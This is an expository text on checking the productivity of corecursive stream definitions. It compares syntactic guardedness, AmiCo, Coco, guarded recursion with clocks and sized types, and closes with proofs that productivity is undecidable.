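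The Fibonacci numbers make a better test:

```
fib = 0 :: 1 :: add fib (tail fib)
```

`add` adds two streams element by element, and its level is the smaller of its two arguments' levels, which is −1. The two constructors raise this to 1. Telford and Turner point out that a rival system, in which types record how many elements a stream is sure to have, rejects this definition.

The checker infers from the code that `map` leaves levels unchanged, so the programmer doesn't have to declare it. `map` removes one element from its input and adds one to its output. These changes cancel, and the recursive call gives the equation L = min(L, 0), whose largest solution is L = 0. A function that may drop any number of elements before it returns gives an equation like L = min(−1, L − 1). No integer solves this equation, so the checker assigns the function the lowest level, −ω.

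The analysis still rejects some productive definitions, as every sound test must, given that productivity is undecidable. One example is this:

```
f = head (tail f) :: 1 :: f
```

The second element is 1, so the first is 1 too, and the stream consists of 1s. But `head (tail f)` has level −2, so the analysis gives the definition a level of −1 and rejects it. Telford and Turner argue that such rejections are easy to explain to students, because an element should depend only on earlier elements, and here the first depends on the second. It is harder to explain why the analysis rejects definitions that take a function out of a pair and apply it to the corecursive call. The analysis doesn't track what the pair contains, so it uses the worst case.

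The method is fully automatic and accepts every definition that Coquand's rule accepts. Its worst-case running time is exponential for functions that take other functions as arguments, though Telford and Turner expected polynomial time in practice.

The wider analysis is harder to trust than Rocq's rule, which can be stated in one sentence. It needs several mutually dependent operators, a solver for equations between levels, and a soundness proof of many pages. If such a checker is used to screen untrusted programs, an error anywhere in it may let through a program that hangs. In a proof assistant, an error may let through a false theorem. That seems a good reason to keep the built-in test crude and look for the extra power elsewhere.

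### Proving productivity inside the proof assistant

AmiCo lets users write corecursive definitions freely and translates them into constructions that Isabelle's existing kernel can check, so it adds no axioms and does not enlarge the trusted core.

The central notion is a friend. *Defining Nonprimitively (Co)recursive Functions in Isabelle/HOL* (Blanchette, Bouzy and colleagues, 2025) describes a friend as a function that needs to take apart at most one constructor of its input for each constructor of output. `map` and `add` are friends. To register a function as a friend, the user gives an equation for it with a constructor on the outside and proves two statements. The first is the equation itself, which is trivial to prove if it is the function's own definition. The second is that the function respects the one-constructor limit, and a standard proof command usually proves it.

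After that, the friend may appear anywhere around a corecursive call. `s1` and `s2` both go through with no further work once `map` is a friend. A friend may even stand outside the constructors, as in this version of the Fibonacci numbers, which Rocq would reject immediately:

```
fib = add (0 :: 1 :: fib) (0 :: fib)
```

AmiCo classifies a function only as a friend or not a friend. `tail` is not a friend because it needs two constructors of input to produce its first constructor of output, so AmiCo rejects `s3` even though the definition has an extra constructor.

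AmiCo also accepts calls with no constructor around them if the user proves that only finitely many can occur in a row. Blanchette and colleagues give the example of a program that lists the primes. It takes two numbers, m and n. If they have no common factor, it outputs n. Otherwise it tries n + 1 without outputting anything. An earlier published version could search forever when m was 0, and nobody had noticed. The termination proof that AmiCo requires cannot be completed with that mistake in place.

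Charguéraud's theory covers many more definitions, but the user has more to prove. It treats a definition as an equation x = F(x), and the user must prove that F is contractive. For streams, say that x and y agree up to i if their first i elements are the same. F is contractive if, whenever x and y agree up to every number below i, F(x) and F(y) agree up to i, so each application of F fixes at least one more element. The equation then has exactly one solution, because applying F n times to any stream settles the first n elements.

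For `s1`, F(x) is `0 :: map (+1) x`. If x and y agree on their first i − 1 elements, so do `map (+1) x` and `map (+1) y`, and putting a 0 in front gives agreement on i elements. For `s3`, `tail` reduces the agreement from i − 1 elements to i − 2, and the two new elements bring it back to i. The `F` for `s4` fails at i = 1, because the first element of F(x) is `head x`, and x and y may have different heads when they aren't assumed to agree on any elements.

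Kim and colleagues object that none of this work can be reused for another definition. `s2` differs from `s1` by only a single `map` but needs a new proof, and the proofs get longer as the definitions do. The theory does handle functions like `filter`, which work only on some inputs. Charguéraud's talk slides show the user writing F for `filter`, taking its fixed point, and proving that the expected equation holds for any stream with infinitely many elements that pass the test.

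Charguéraud obtains the fixed point using Hilbert's epsilon operator, which picks an object with a given property, if one exists, without providing a way to find it. The method is therefore better suited to reasoning about a stream than to computing its elements in Rocq.

### Why a sum is not enough

Coco is designed to combine AmiCo's convenience with coverage close to Charguéraud's. The obvious way to get both is to give each function a number, +1 for every element it produces and −1 for every element it consumes, and accept a definition if its numbers add up to at least 1. `::` counts as +1, `map` as 0 and `tail` as −1. The totals for `s1`, `s2` and `s3` are all 1, so this scheme accepts all three, including `s3`, which AmiCo does not accept.

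The scheme fails on the last two streams. `s4` and `s5` each contain two `::`, one `head` and one `tail`. If `head` counts −1, both totals are 0 and the scheme rejects the good stream along with the bad one. If `head` counts 0, both totals are 1 and the scheme accepts both. No other value for `head` helps, because the two definitions have the same parts and therefore the same total. They differ only in where `head` appears. In `s4` it supplies the first element, when nothing is known yet, and in `s5` the second.

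Kim and colleagues replace the single number by levels that depend on the type. For a stream, level n means knowing the first n elements. For a plain number there are only two levels, since one either knows it or doesn't. For a pair of a number and a stream, a level consists of one level for each part. The productivity of a function then states, for each level of its output, which levels of its input are needed:

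- To know the first n elements of `a :: s`, where n is at least 1, one must know `a` and the first n − 1 elements of `s`.
- To know `head s`, one must know the first element of `s`.
- To know the first n elements of `tail s`, where n is at least 1, one must know the first n + 1 elements of `s`.

Coco composes these statements along the structure of the definition. For the first element of `s5`, the rule for `::` asks for the number 0, which is a constant, and for no elements of what follows. For the first two elements, it asks for one element of `head s5 :: tail s5`, which means knowing `head s5`, which means knowing the first element of `s5`. Continuing in this way gives:

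| To know this much of the result | `s4` must already know of itself | `s5` must already know of itself |
|---|---|---|
| First element | First element | Nothing |
| First 2 elements | First element | First element |
| First 3 elements | First 2 elements | First 2 elements |
| First 4 elements | First 3 elements | First 3 elements |

Coco accepts a definition if the amount of its own output it needs is always smaller than the amount it produces. `s5` meets this condition in every row. `s4` fails only in the first row, which matches the unfolding by hand, where only its first element was in doubt. The library represents these tables as arithmetical formulas, and an automatic solver checks the condition for all n at once.

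Telford and Turner's analysis, 28 years older, also separates the two streams, because it takes a minimum at each constructor where the simple scheme takes a sum. By its rules, `s4` has level 1 + min(−1, 0) = 0 and `s5` has level 1 + min(ω, 0) = 1. Coco also makes productivity an ordinary mathematical statement inside Rocq, which a user can assume, or prove by hand when the automation fails. For example, a user can define a stream that begins with a list l and continues with f applied to the stream itself, where f is unknown, by assuming that f consumes fewer elements than l contains. A built-in test has to decide about f when it checks the definition.

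The levels also work for types other than streams, such as infinite trees and pairs of streams. Coco uses them to prove automatically that a level-by-level tree labelling, like the one that took Danielsson so much effort, is productive.

A difficulty remains for functions like `map` that are themselves corecursive. Proving that `map` needs only n elements of input to produce n elements of output requires already knowing this about the call to `map` in its own definition. Coco avoids this circularity by using induction on n. It assumes the claim for the first n elements and proves it for the first n + 1, which works because the inner call to `map` only has to supply n of them. The user must state the expected productivity, and the library proves it.

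### What Coco costs

Coco is a library, so it leaves Rocq's kernel alone, but it asks for a good deal of boilerplate. For `s1` the user writes the right-hand side twice, once in the normal way and once as a composition of building blocks:

```
cons ∘ (const 0 ⊗ map S)
```

Here `S` adds 1 and `⊗` pairs the results of two functions. The user translates from one form to the other by hand, and Rocq checks that they agree. When the definition involves pattern matching, Rocq may not be able to verify this by computation alone, in which case the user has to prove it as a separate lemma. One command then establishes that the stream exists, and another establishes that it satisfies its equation. Kim and colleagues concede that AmiCo is better engineered in this respect.

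The library also depends on axioms. One makes two streams equal if they have the same elements, and another makes two functions equal if they have the same results. The rest are classical axioms, which make every statement either true or false, in a form that definitions can use, and let one choose an object after proving that it exists. These are standard in mathematics, and few people would doubt a theorem because of them. However, an axiom in Rocq has no code to run, and a gatekeeper that forbids all axioms would reject every definition made with Coco. Its users would have to persuade whoever runs the gatekeeper to allow these few by name.

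The hardest definitions mix recursion with corecursion, as `filter` does when it skips elements before producing one. Coco allows some rounds of a definition to add no element, as long as repeated rounds keep adding them. It can verify this automatically when two streams refer to each other and only one of them adds an element, so that a new element appears every second round. For `filter` there is no such fixed number of rounds, so the user must prove by hand that the skipping always ends, by showing that a technical condition on levels holds, which Kim and colleagues call semi-well-foundedness. AmiCo requires only an ordinary termination proof for the calls that skip.

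## Recording productivity in types

Rocq's guardedness test can't see inside the functions that surround a corecursive call. A type can supply the missing information, since the checker consults a function's type wherever a program uses it. Clouston, Bizjak and colleagues (2016), in *The Guarded Lambda-Calculus*, show what the type would have to record, using two definitions that differ only in the order of two arguments:

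```
toggle = 1 :: 0 :: toggle
interleave (x :: xs) ys = x :: interleave ys xs

folds  = interleave toggle folds
folds' = interleave folds' toggle
```

`folds` is productive. It lists the left and right creases, written 1 and 0, made by repeatedly folding a strip of paper in the same direction. `folds'` is unproductive, because computing its first element requires its first element. Rocq rejects both definitions. An ordinary type checker accepts both, because the type of `interleave` records only that it takes two streams and returns a stream. The definitions differ in productivity because `interleave` needs the first element of its first argument immediately, but needs nothing from its second argument until it has produced an element.

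### Values that arrive one step later

Nakano (2017), in *A modal typing system for self-referential programs and specifications*, sets out in full an idea that dates from 2000. It adds one type former, the later modality, which most authors now write ▷ and pronounce "later". A value of type ▷A is a value of type A that becomes available only at the next step. The type of streams then satisfies this equation:

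```
Str A ≅ A × ▷Str A
```

In words, a stream of As is an A now, together with a stream of As one step later. All recursion goes through a single operation:

```
fix : (▷A → A) → A
```

Given a function that makes an A now from an A that arrives one step later, `fix` returns an A. Unrestricted recursion, as in Haskell, corresponds to the type (A → A) → A. That type allows `x = x`, because the identity function has type A → A. The identity function does not have type ▷A → A, so `fix` can't be applied to it.

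The basic operations on streams follow from the equation for `Str`:

```
(::) : A → ▷Str A → Str A
head : Str A → A
tail : Str A → ▷Str A
```

Two more operations, `delay` and `adv`, handle delayed values. The notation follows *Garlene*, a library for the proof assistant Lean (Stepanenko, Bahr and Møgelberg, 2026). `delay e` has type ▷A if e has type A one step from now. Inside e, and only there, `adv x` opens a value x of type ▷A that came from outside the `delay`. A value that exists now may also appear inside `delay`, since it will still exist later, although some related systems restrict this to prevent memory leaks.

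The stream `s3`, which is 0 followed by 1s, becomes:

```
s3 = fix (λ s → 0 :: delay (1 :: tail (adv s)))
```

Here s stands for the stream that the definition is constructing. The checker works from the inside outwards:

| Expression | Type | Time |
|---|---|---|
| `s` | ▷Str Nat | now |
| `adv s` | Str Nat | one step later |
| `tail (adv s)` | ▷Str Nat | one step later |
| `1 :: tail (adv s)` | Str Nat | one step later |
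| `delay (1 :: tail (adv s))` | ▷Str Nat | now |
| `0 :: delay (1 :: tail (adv s))` | Str Nat | now |

The function inside `fix` takes a ▷Str Nat and returns a Str Nat, so the definition type-checks. `tail` adds a delay of one step, but the definition applies it one step later, where the inner `::` takes a stream that is delayed once more.

The definition of `s4`, whose first element refers to itself, fails at the first `::`:

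```
s4 = fix (λ s → head s :: delay (1 :: tail (adv s)))
```

`head` takes a `Str Nat`, but `s` has type `▷Str Nat`. Writing `head (adv s)` fails because this `adv` is not inside a `delay`. Writing `delay (head (adv s))` also fails, because it has type `▷Nat` and the first argument of `::` must be a `Nat`. The well-behaved `s5` contains the same operations as `s4`, but it type-checks because its `head (adv s)` is inside the `delay`.

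A definition that has the right type is productive, so no separate guardedness test is necessary. Type checking also accepts only one of the two paper-folding definitions. Clouston and colleagues give `interleave` the type Str A → ▷Str A → Str A. The stream under construction has type ▷Str Nat, so it can be the second argument but not the first.

Types help even more with functions that take other functions as arguments. In 2013 Atkey and McBride, in *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion*, gave the example of a function that merges two streams in whatever way its caller chooses:

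```
merge f (x :: xs) (y :: ys) = f x y (merge f xs ys)
```

The right-hand side of `merge` has no constructor, so a syntactic test has to reject the definition. Rejecting it would be correct if callers could supply an f that returns its third argument, since `merge` would then loop. Atkey and McBride rule out that f by requiring the type Integer → Integer → ▷Str Integer → Str Integer. Every f of this type makes `merge` productive, so the person who writes `merge` doesn't need to know which functions callers will pass to it.

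### Causal functions

With ▷ alone, every function of type Str A → Str B is causal, which means that element n of its output depends only on the first n elements of its input. A server should be causal, because it can't read requests that have not arrived.

Causal types also distinguish the working counter server `serve` from `late`, which deadlocks because it reads a second request before it answers the first. After the first request, the remaining requests have type ▷Str Request, so no program can read the second before it has produced a reply. `serve` therefore type-checks at Nat → Str Request → Str Nat, and `late` does not. If `late` reads inside a `delay`, it can have the type Nat → Str Request → ▷Str Nat, which records that its replies come one step late.

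Unfortunately, causality also excludes some productive functions that people want. `tail` itself returns a ▷Str A, and with ▷ alone there is no way to write a `tail` that returns a Str A. The following function fails for a similar reason:

```
every2nd (x :: y :: rest) = x :: every2nd rest
```

Its second output is the third element of its input, which arrives one step too late. Atkey and McBride found the same difficulty with `take`, which copies the first n elements of a stream into a finite list. The list has to be complete now, but every stream element after the first arrives later. So a language with only ▷ lets programmers construct endless streams but not extract the first n elements as a finite list.

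### Clocks

Atkey and McBride's solution is to distinguish a stream that a program is still constructing from one that is complete. They label each ▷ with a clock κ, which stands for a separate sequence of steps:

```
Str^κ A  ≅ A × ▷^κ Str^κ A
Stream A = ∀κ. Str^κ A
force    : (∀κ. ▷^κ A) → (∀κ. A)
```

`Str^κ A` is the type of streams under construction on clock κ, and `Stream A` is the type of streams that work on every clock. For any number of elements, some clock has enough steps left to deliver them, so a value of type `Stream A` can be used as a finished stream. `force` removes a delay. If a value is one step away on every clock, it is already available on every clock, because there is always a clock with another step to run.

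With `force`, there is a `tail` of type Stream A → Stream A, and `every2nd` becomes:

```
every2nd = fix (λ g s → head s :: delay ((adv g) (tail (tail s))))
```

This function has type Stream A → Str^κ A. Its input is a complete stream, so it can read any number of elements ahead, and only the output is still being built. Quantifying over κ then makes the output a complete stream too, which gives the type Stream A → Stream A.

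To keep this from readmitting bad definitions, a program may quantify over κ only where no variable in scope has a type that mentions κ. In the definition of `s4`, the variable s has type ▷^κ Str^κ Nat. The definition therefore can't quantify over κ while s is in scope, which it would need to do to take the head of its own unfinished result.

Even a function as simple as `map` shows the difference between the two kinds of stream. Atkey and McBride compare it with `maap`, a variant that processes elements two at a time. The two functions give the same results on finished streams. But replacing `map` with `maap` in the definition `s1 = 0 :: map (+1) s1` makes the program hang, because `maap` waits for two elements when only one exists. The type of `map` takes `Str^κ` to `Str^κ`, whereas the type of `maap` takes `Stream` to `Stream`, so the checker accepts the definition with `map` and rejects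 the one with `maap`.

Clocks can also express the nested fixed points that describe programs which read finitely many inputs between outputs. Atkey and McBride put ▷^κ on the outer recursion, which produces outputs, and leave the inner recursion, which reads inputs, as ordinary data. The function that runs such a program requires a finished input stream, since the program may read any finite number of elements before its next output.

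Clouston and colleagues replace clock variables with a single type former, ■, for values that are available in full now, and define finished streams as ■Str A. Their system corresponds to having just one clock.

### Clocked and cubical type theories

These systems have simple types, which can describe programs but can't state theorems about them. Later work added ▷ and clocks to dependent type theory, the kind of language behind Agda and Rocq. Clocked Type Theory introduced ticks, which *The clocks they are adjunctions* (2018) describes as evidence that time has passed. In this theory, ▷A is a special kind of function type from ticks to A, so a program gets a value of type A by applying a delayed value to a tick. Proofs can use ticks in the same way, so one can reason about a delayed value much as one would about an ordinary one.

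In *Greatest HITs*, Kristensen, Møgelberg and Vezzosi (2021) combined this with cubical type theory, in which a proof that two things are equal is a path between them. They did so because, in most proof assistants, two endless objects may match at every step but not be provably equal, so a theorem about one doesn't carry over to the other. In their Clocked Cubical Type Theory, matching at every step coincides with equality for finitely branching transition systems, which describe programs with finitely many possible next moves from each state.

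Guarded Cubical Agda implements most of this theory, but Stepanenko and colleagues report that nobody maintains it anymore and that no major proof assistant supports guarded recursion directly. Garlene partly fills the gap. It is less expressive, with only simple types and a single clock, but it has its own logic for proving properties of programs. Its soundness proof is in Lean, and users can turn its theorems into ordinary Lean theorems. Anyone who trusts Lean therefore doesn't also have to trust a new productivity checker.

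### A value as a sequence of approximations

Clouston and colleagues interpret the rules for ▷ in a mathematical structure called the topos of trees. In it, a type is a sequence of sets, one for each stage 1, 2, 3 and so on, with functions that take each element at one stage to an element at the stage before by forgetting the newest information.

For Str Nat, the set at stage n contains the lists of n numbers, and going back a stage drops the last number. ▷A is the same sequence as A, moved along by one. At stage 1 it contains a single dummy value, which carries no information, and at stage n + 1 it contains whatever A contains at stage n. A function of type ▷A → A therefore turns what one knew at the previous stage into what one knows now, and `fix` applies it again and again. For `s3` this gives:

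```
stage 1:  from nothing  get  0
stage 2:  from 0        get  0, 1
stage 3:  from 0, 1     get  0, 1, 1
```

`s4` fails at stage 1 because it needs the head of a stream about which nothing is known. Each round must determine one more element. This is the same as Charguéraud's contractivity condition, but here it follows from the types, so the user doesn't have to prove it.

Functions from streams to streams are causal because each consists of a function at every stage, and the function at stage n has only n inputs from which to compute its n outputs. An element of a type quantified over a clock is a choice of one element at every stage, each agreeing with the one before. For streams, such a choice is a complete infinite stream.

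Stages also allow some types that Turner's restrictions forbid because they contain functions that take the same type as input. The type D ≅ Nat + ▷(D → D), whose values are either numbers or delayed functions on D, is harmless because each stage of D depends only on earlier stages. Clouston and colleagues define `fix` itself using a similar type, and Stepanenko and colleagues use one to give a meaning to every program in a small functional language with general recursion.

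Atkey and McBride use a related model, in which clocks count down to zero, to prove that a complete program never crashes or hangs if the checker accepts it. Their model ignores delays when running a program, so the types affect only the checking, and the programmer can run the program they had in mind. This is an important advantage over Danielsson's embedded languages, where passing the checker could make a program exponentially slower.

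### What finite stages leave out

Clocks recover an ordinary coinductive type only if each type constructor in its definition gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the stages are assembled into a finished object. Finite sets fail this condition, but pairs and alternatives meet it, so streams and the delay type cause no problems.

For example, the set of all lists of n zeros and ones is finite at every stage n, with 2 elements at stage 1, 4 at stage 2 and 8 at stage 3. Dropping the last digit of each list turns each set into the one before. Together, however, these sets describe the set of all endless streams of zeros and ones, which is infinite. A type meant for programs with finitely many possible next moves could therefore also contain programs with infinitely many.

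Statements about existence have a similar problem. At every stage n, some number is larger than n, but no single number is larger than every n. This matters for proving that something eventually happens, because "eventually" means that there is a step at which it happens.

Clocked Cubical Type Theory avoids both problems, but its theorems are about the sets of a cubical model, and it is not obvious that they hold for ordinary sets. Møgelberg (2025), in *Multi-clocked Guarded Recursion Beyond ω*, repairs the ordinary model by adding more stages, starting with ω, the first position after all the finite numbers. At stage ω, a finite set of streams has to be a finite set of complete streams, so the example with 2, 4 and 8 elements can't continue. A few extra stages are not enough, since a similar example could start growing only after ω. Møgelberg therefore lets the stages run up to ω₁, the first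 uncountable ordinal. A set that keeps growing becomes infinite after countably many increases, and there is always a later stage at which it would have to be finite.

With this many stages, finite sets, finite probability distributions, and existence claims that range over a countable set all satisfy the condition. Møgelberg also shows that a theorem proved with clocks holds for ordinary sets if it can be stated without clocks.

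However many stages the model has, existence claims over a large enough set still fail, because one can ask for something beyond the current stage. Møgelberg gives a test for types that come from operations and equations, as finite sets come from union and its laws. Given enough stages, such a type is safe if both sides of every equation contain the same variables. The law x ∪ y = y ∪ x passes, but a type with the equation x = y, which makes all elements equal, fails the test and also breaks the condition. These problems don't affect a server that always gives one reply of a fixed type, but they would affect a model of that server in which the network may deliver any of several messages next.

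### Sized types

The main rival to ▷ puts a number in the type instead of a delay. John Hughes, Lars Pareto and Amr Sabry introduced these sized types in 1996 as a way of proving reactive systems correct. *Type-Based Termination for Futures* (2021) uses the notation stream_A[i] for streams whose first i + 1 elements are safe to observe. After that, anything may happen, including an endless loop. The arithmetic is simpler if Str[i] A means that the first i elements are safe:

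```
(::) : A → Str[i] A → Str[i+1] A
head : Str[i+1] A → A
tail : Str[i+1] A → Str[i] A
```

If the recursive calls in a corecursive definition deliver i elements, the definition must deliver i + 1. A stream whose definition meets this requirement for every i is productive.

The counter server shows how the two styles compare. `total` computes the new total from the old one and a request:

```
-- with the later modality
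serve : Nat → Str^κ Request → Str^κ Nat
serve = fix (λ g n rs →
          let m = total n (head rs)
          in m :: delay ((adv g) m (adv (tail rs))))

-- with sizes
serve : Nat → Str[i] Request → Str[i] Nat
serve n (r :: rs) = total n r :: serve (total n r) rs
```

In the sized version, suppose i + 1 requests are safe to read. Taking `r` leaves i of them in `rs`, the recursive call turns those into i replies, and `::` adds one more. The deadlocking server `late` has the type `Nat → Str[i+1] Request → Str[i] Nat`, because it always needs i + 1 requests to deliver i replies.

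The sized version is easier to write. Its body is the original program, and all the new information is in the signature, whereas the other version has `fix`, `delay` and `adv` throughout. Much of this clutter is avoidable. In *Pure Type Systems with Corecursion on Streams* (Severi and de Vries, 2012), the checker keeps track of time, using statements of the form "a has type A at time i". When it checks a stream at time i, it checks the part after `::` at time i + 1, and the recursive variable is available only from time i + 1. The programmer can then write the stream of zeros as a fixed point whose body is `0 :: xs`, with no marks for delays.

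Checkers can also infer sizes. In *Practical Sized Typing for Coq*, Chan and Bowman (2019) added optional sized types to Coq's kernel, along with an algorithm that infers sizes in unannotated programs so that existing Coq code would still work. They later retitled the paper *Is Sized Typing for Coq Practical?* and concluded that the inference was too slow to replace the syntactic test.

Sizes apply to data as well as codata. For finite data, the index is an upper bound on the size of a value, and a recursive function may call itself only on something smaller. *Decidability of Type-checking in the Calculus of Algebraic Constructions with Size Annotations* describes how a checker can use the fact that x − y is never larger than x. This fact is needed to show that division by repeated subtraction terminates, which a test that accepts recursive calls only on pieces of the original argument would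 miss. Atkey and McBride use clocks only for corecursion and leave open whether a similar method could handle termination.

Sizes can be more precise as well. `tail` has a useful type without any need to finish the stream first. If the size language allows doubling, `every2nd` can have the type Str[2i] A → Str[i] A, and otherwise it has to demand a complete stream, as it does with clocks. Clouston and colleagues describe a definition of the Thue–Morse sequence, a well-known sequence of zeros and ones, that needs this sort of arithmetic:

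```
thuemorse = 0 :: tail (expand thuemorse)
expand (x :: s) = x :: (1 - x) :: expand s
```

`expand` follows each digit with its opposite, and the stream is productive only because `expand` yields two elements for each one it reads. The ▷ modality can't express this ratio, so the checker rejects the definition until the programmer unfolds it once by hand, as `0 :: 1 :: expand (tail (expand thuemorse))`. If sizes could be doubled, `expand` could have the type Str[i] Nat → Str[2i] Nat.

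Their other example is beyond both methods as described here. It has the same form, but its helper produces two elements after reading a 0 and one after reading a 1. The definition is productive if the stream begins with 0 and hangs if it begins with 1, so a checker would have to examine the values as well as the types.

Both methods are modular, since a caller needs only a function's type, not its code. Clocks have the advantage that quantifying over the clock in a complete definition leaves an ordinary stream type, so the rest of the program need not mention clocks. Atkey and McBride remark that sized types impose a similar discipline "globally". For a large program, where most of the code only uses streams that a few library functions produce, keeping the discipline local seems worth the extra notation inside those functions.

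The choice also depends on which tools are available. Agda's built-in sized types are logically inconsistent, so they shouldn't be used to decide which programs to accept. Garlene is the safer option for someone who can work with one clock and simple types. A server written as a step function and passed to `unfold` needs neither method.

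## What a productivity checker can decide and what it must reject

Every productivity test described so far rejects some productive definitions. No test can accept every productive definition and reject every unproductive one, because a stream can be defined to produce its next element only after a given Turing machine halts, and halting is undecidable.

### A stream that waits for a machine

Let M be any Turing machine, and let `run n` start M on the input n and return 0 when M halts. In their proof, Endrullis, Grabmayer and Hendriks (2009), in *Complexity of Fractran and Productivity*, use this definition:

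```
go 0 n = 0 :: go (run n) (n+1)
```

`go` has no equation for any first argument other than 0, so it can't produce an element until its first argument has become 0. Starting from `go 0 0` gives:

```
go 0 0 = 0 :: go (run 0) 1
       = 0 :: 0 :: go (run 1) 2         once M has halted on 0
       = 0 :: 0 :: 0 :: go (run 2) 3    once M has halted on 1
```

Given a machine M, we can write a program that outputs a zero, then runs M on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, outputting another zero each time M halts. If M halts on every input, the resulting stream is productive. If M halts on inputs 0 to 6 but runs forever on 7, the stream produces eight zeros and then nothing. A program that could decide productivity could therefore decide whether any given machine halts on every input, which is impossible.

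In a total language, the checker rejects the `run` used in this definition because `run` may never return. The recursive call to `go` is acceptable because it is directly under a constructor.

### Harder than halting

If a machine halts on a given input, one can confirm this by running it and waiting. Watching a stream never settles whether it is productive, because the next element might never arrive, and a long delay might only mean that it is slow to compute. A program can list all the halting computations by running every machine on every input, a little longer each time. But no program can list all the productive stream definitions, or all the unproductive ones, as Simonsen (2009) proved in *The Π⁰₂-Completeness of Most of the Properties of Rewriting Systems You Care About*.

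Simonsen classifies the difficulty of deciding productivity as Π⁰₂-complete, as do Endrullis and colleagues. Π⁰₂ is the class of questions of the form "for every d, is there an n such that ...?", where a computer can check the missing condition for any given d and n. For productivity, the condition is that n steps of evaluation produce the first d elements. "Complete" means that every other question in the class can be translated into a question about productivity.

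Suppose we had a device that could determine whether any given computation halts. We could use it to check whether a program ever produces element 0 of its stream, then element 1, and so on, and we would eventually detect any unproductive stream. But to confirm that a stream is productive, we would have to check infinitely many elements.

Restricting the language to very simple streams does not help much. Endrullis and colleagues prove the same degree for streams that contain only the symbol •, built with a few operations that pick out and rearrange elements. They give this example, in which `drop 9` removes nine elements:

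```
collatz = • :: zip collatz (every6th (drop 9 collatz))

zip s t    = head s :: zip t (tail s)
every6th s = head s :: every6th (drop 6 s)
```

If the positions are numbered from 1, position 1 holds •, and `zip` fills the rest by alternating between its two arguments. An even position n therefore copies position n/2, and an odd position n after the first copies position 3n + 1. This is the rule of the Collatz sequence. To compute position 3, a program has to visit positions 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, which holds •.

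The stream `collatz` is productive if and only if the Collatz sequence reaches 1 from every starting number, so a checker could not correctly accept or reject it without settling that question. Agda could still accept the program that generates a Collatz sequence, because doing so doesn't require an answer.

### Every checker misses a stream

Because productivity is undecidable, no checker classifies every definition correctly. A diagonal argument also shows that, for any checker, some productive streams have no definition it accepts, so a programmer cannot always fix a rejected definition by rewriting it. Turner (2006) gives this argument for functions on numbers in *Church's Thesis and Functional Programming*, and it works the same way for streams.

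Suppose a checker accepts only productive definitions. Go through all possible program texts in order of length, run the checker on each, and keep the accepted ones that define streams of numbers. This gives a list s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Now define a stream d by taking the nth element of sₙ and adding 1. If the list happened to begin with `zeros`, `from 0` and `ones`, the construction would start like this:

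| Stream | Element 0 | Element 1 | Element 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ = `zeros` | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| s₁ = `from 0` | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| s₂ = `ones` | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| d | 1 | 2 | 2 |

d is productive, because finding sₙ takes finitely many steps and so does computing its nth element. But d differs from every sₙ at position n, so it is not on the list, and no accepted definition produces it, however cleverly someone writes it.

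Extending the checker to accept the stream d produces a new list that is missing a different stream. Asking programmers to supply proofs doesn't avoid the problem either, because a program and its proof together form a longer text that a machine still has to check.

The missing stream is an odd program, though, because it contains the whole checker and an interpreter for everything the checker accepts. I doubt many server programmers will ever need it, and the argument does not show that any program they do need is missing.

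### Deciding productivity by counting

For a large class of stream definitions, an algorithm can always decide whether the definition is productive. *Productivity of Stream Definitions* (Endrullis, Grabmayer and colleagues, 2008) describes such a class, which restricts only the functions that a definition may apply to streams. Each of these functions must have a single equation, which removes a fixed number of elements from each argument, outputs a fixed number, and continues with what is left. The functions may not call one another forever without producing output. Ordinary terminating functions may compute the individual elements, but they may not read from a stream, so `head` is forbidden. A stream definition may combine the permitted functions in any way.

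Their main example defines the Thue–Morse sequence:

```
M = 0 :: zip (inv (even M)) (tail M)

zip (x :: s) t = x :: zip t s
inv (x :: s)   = (1 - x) :: inv s
even (x :: s)  = x :: odd s
odd (x :: s)   = even s
```

`even` keeps the elements at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, `inv` swaps 0 and 1, and `zip` alternates between two streams. After the leading 0, the odd positions of M come from `inv (even M)` and the even ones from `tail M`:

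| Position | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Given | 0 |
| 1 | 1 − element 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Element 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 − element 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Element 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 − element 4 | 0 |
| 6 | Element 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 − element 6 | 1 |

The algorithm counts elements and ignores their values. It describes each function by an endless sequence of signs, where − means the function needs another input element and + means it can output one. The sequence for `inv` is −+ repeated, because it reads one element for each one it outputs. The sequence for `even` is −+− repeated, so it reads one element, outputs one, and then reads two for each further output. A function with two arguments has a sequence for each. For `zip`, these are −++ repeated for the first argument and +−+ repeated for the second. The second sequence starts with + because `zip` can output one element before it needs anything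 from its second argument.

Combining the sequences shows how many elements the right-hand side can deliver when a given number of elements of M are already available. Each argument of `zip` sets a limit, and the smaller one decides. The counts below include the leading 0:

| Elements of M available | Limit from `inv (even M)` | Limit from `tail M` | Elements delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
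| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

With no elements available, the definition produces one. With that one available, it produces two, then three, five, seven and so on. The sign sequences all repeat eventually, so the algorithm can work out in finite time whether this growth ever stops. It never stops for M, so M is productive.

The answer can depend on details that make no difference to finished streams. Suppose `zip` took an element from both arguments before producing anything:

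```
zip' (x :: s) (y :: t) = x :: y :: zip' s t
```

When only the leading 0 is available, `tail M` is still empty, so `zip'` can't produce anything and M stops after one element. The algorithm detects this, and also finds that `J = 0 :: 1 :: even J` stops after four elements, so someone whose definition fails learns how many elements the stream produces before it gets stuck.

Telford and Turner's levels can't handle M because they describe each function by a fixed lead or lag. `even` falls further behind its input the longer it runs, so its level is −ω. Endrullis and colleagues report that the original sized types of Hughes, Pareto and Sabry also reject M.

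The class excludes `filter`, because the number of elements it reads depends on their values. The ban on `head` matters more than it seems to. Consider this definition, for some fixed number n:

```
S = 0 :: head (drop n S) :: S
```

From position 2 onwards S repeats itself, so every even position holds a 0 and every odd position holds whatever is at position 1. If n is even, position 1 is a copy of a 0 and the stream is productive. If n is odd, position 1 is defined as itself, so the stream is not productive. Because the definition can look ahead, counting elements in order is no longer enough to decide productivity. `collatz` also depends on looking ahead, since its `zip` uses `head` to delay inspecting its argument. With versions of `zip` and `every6th` that satisfy the restrictions, `collatz` produces two elements and stops, regardless of how the Collatz sequence behaves.

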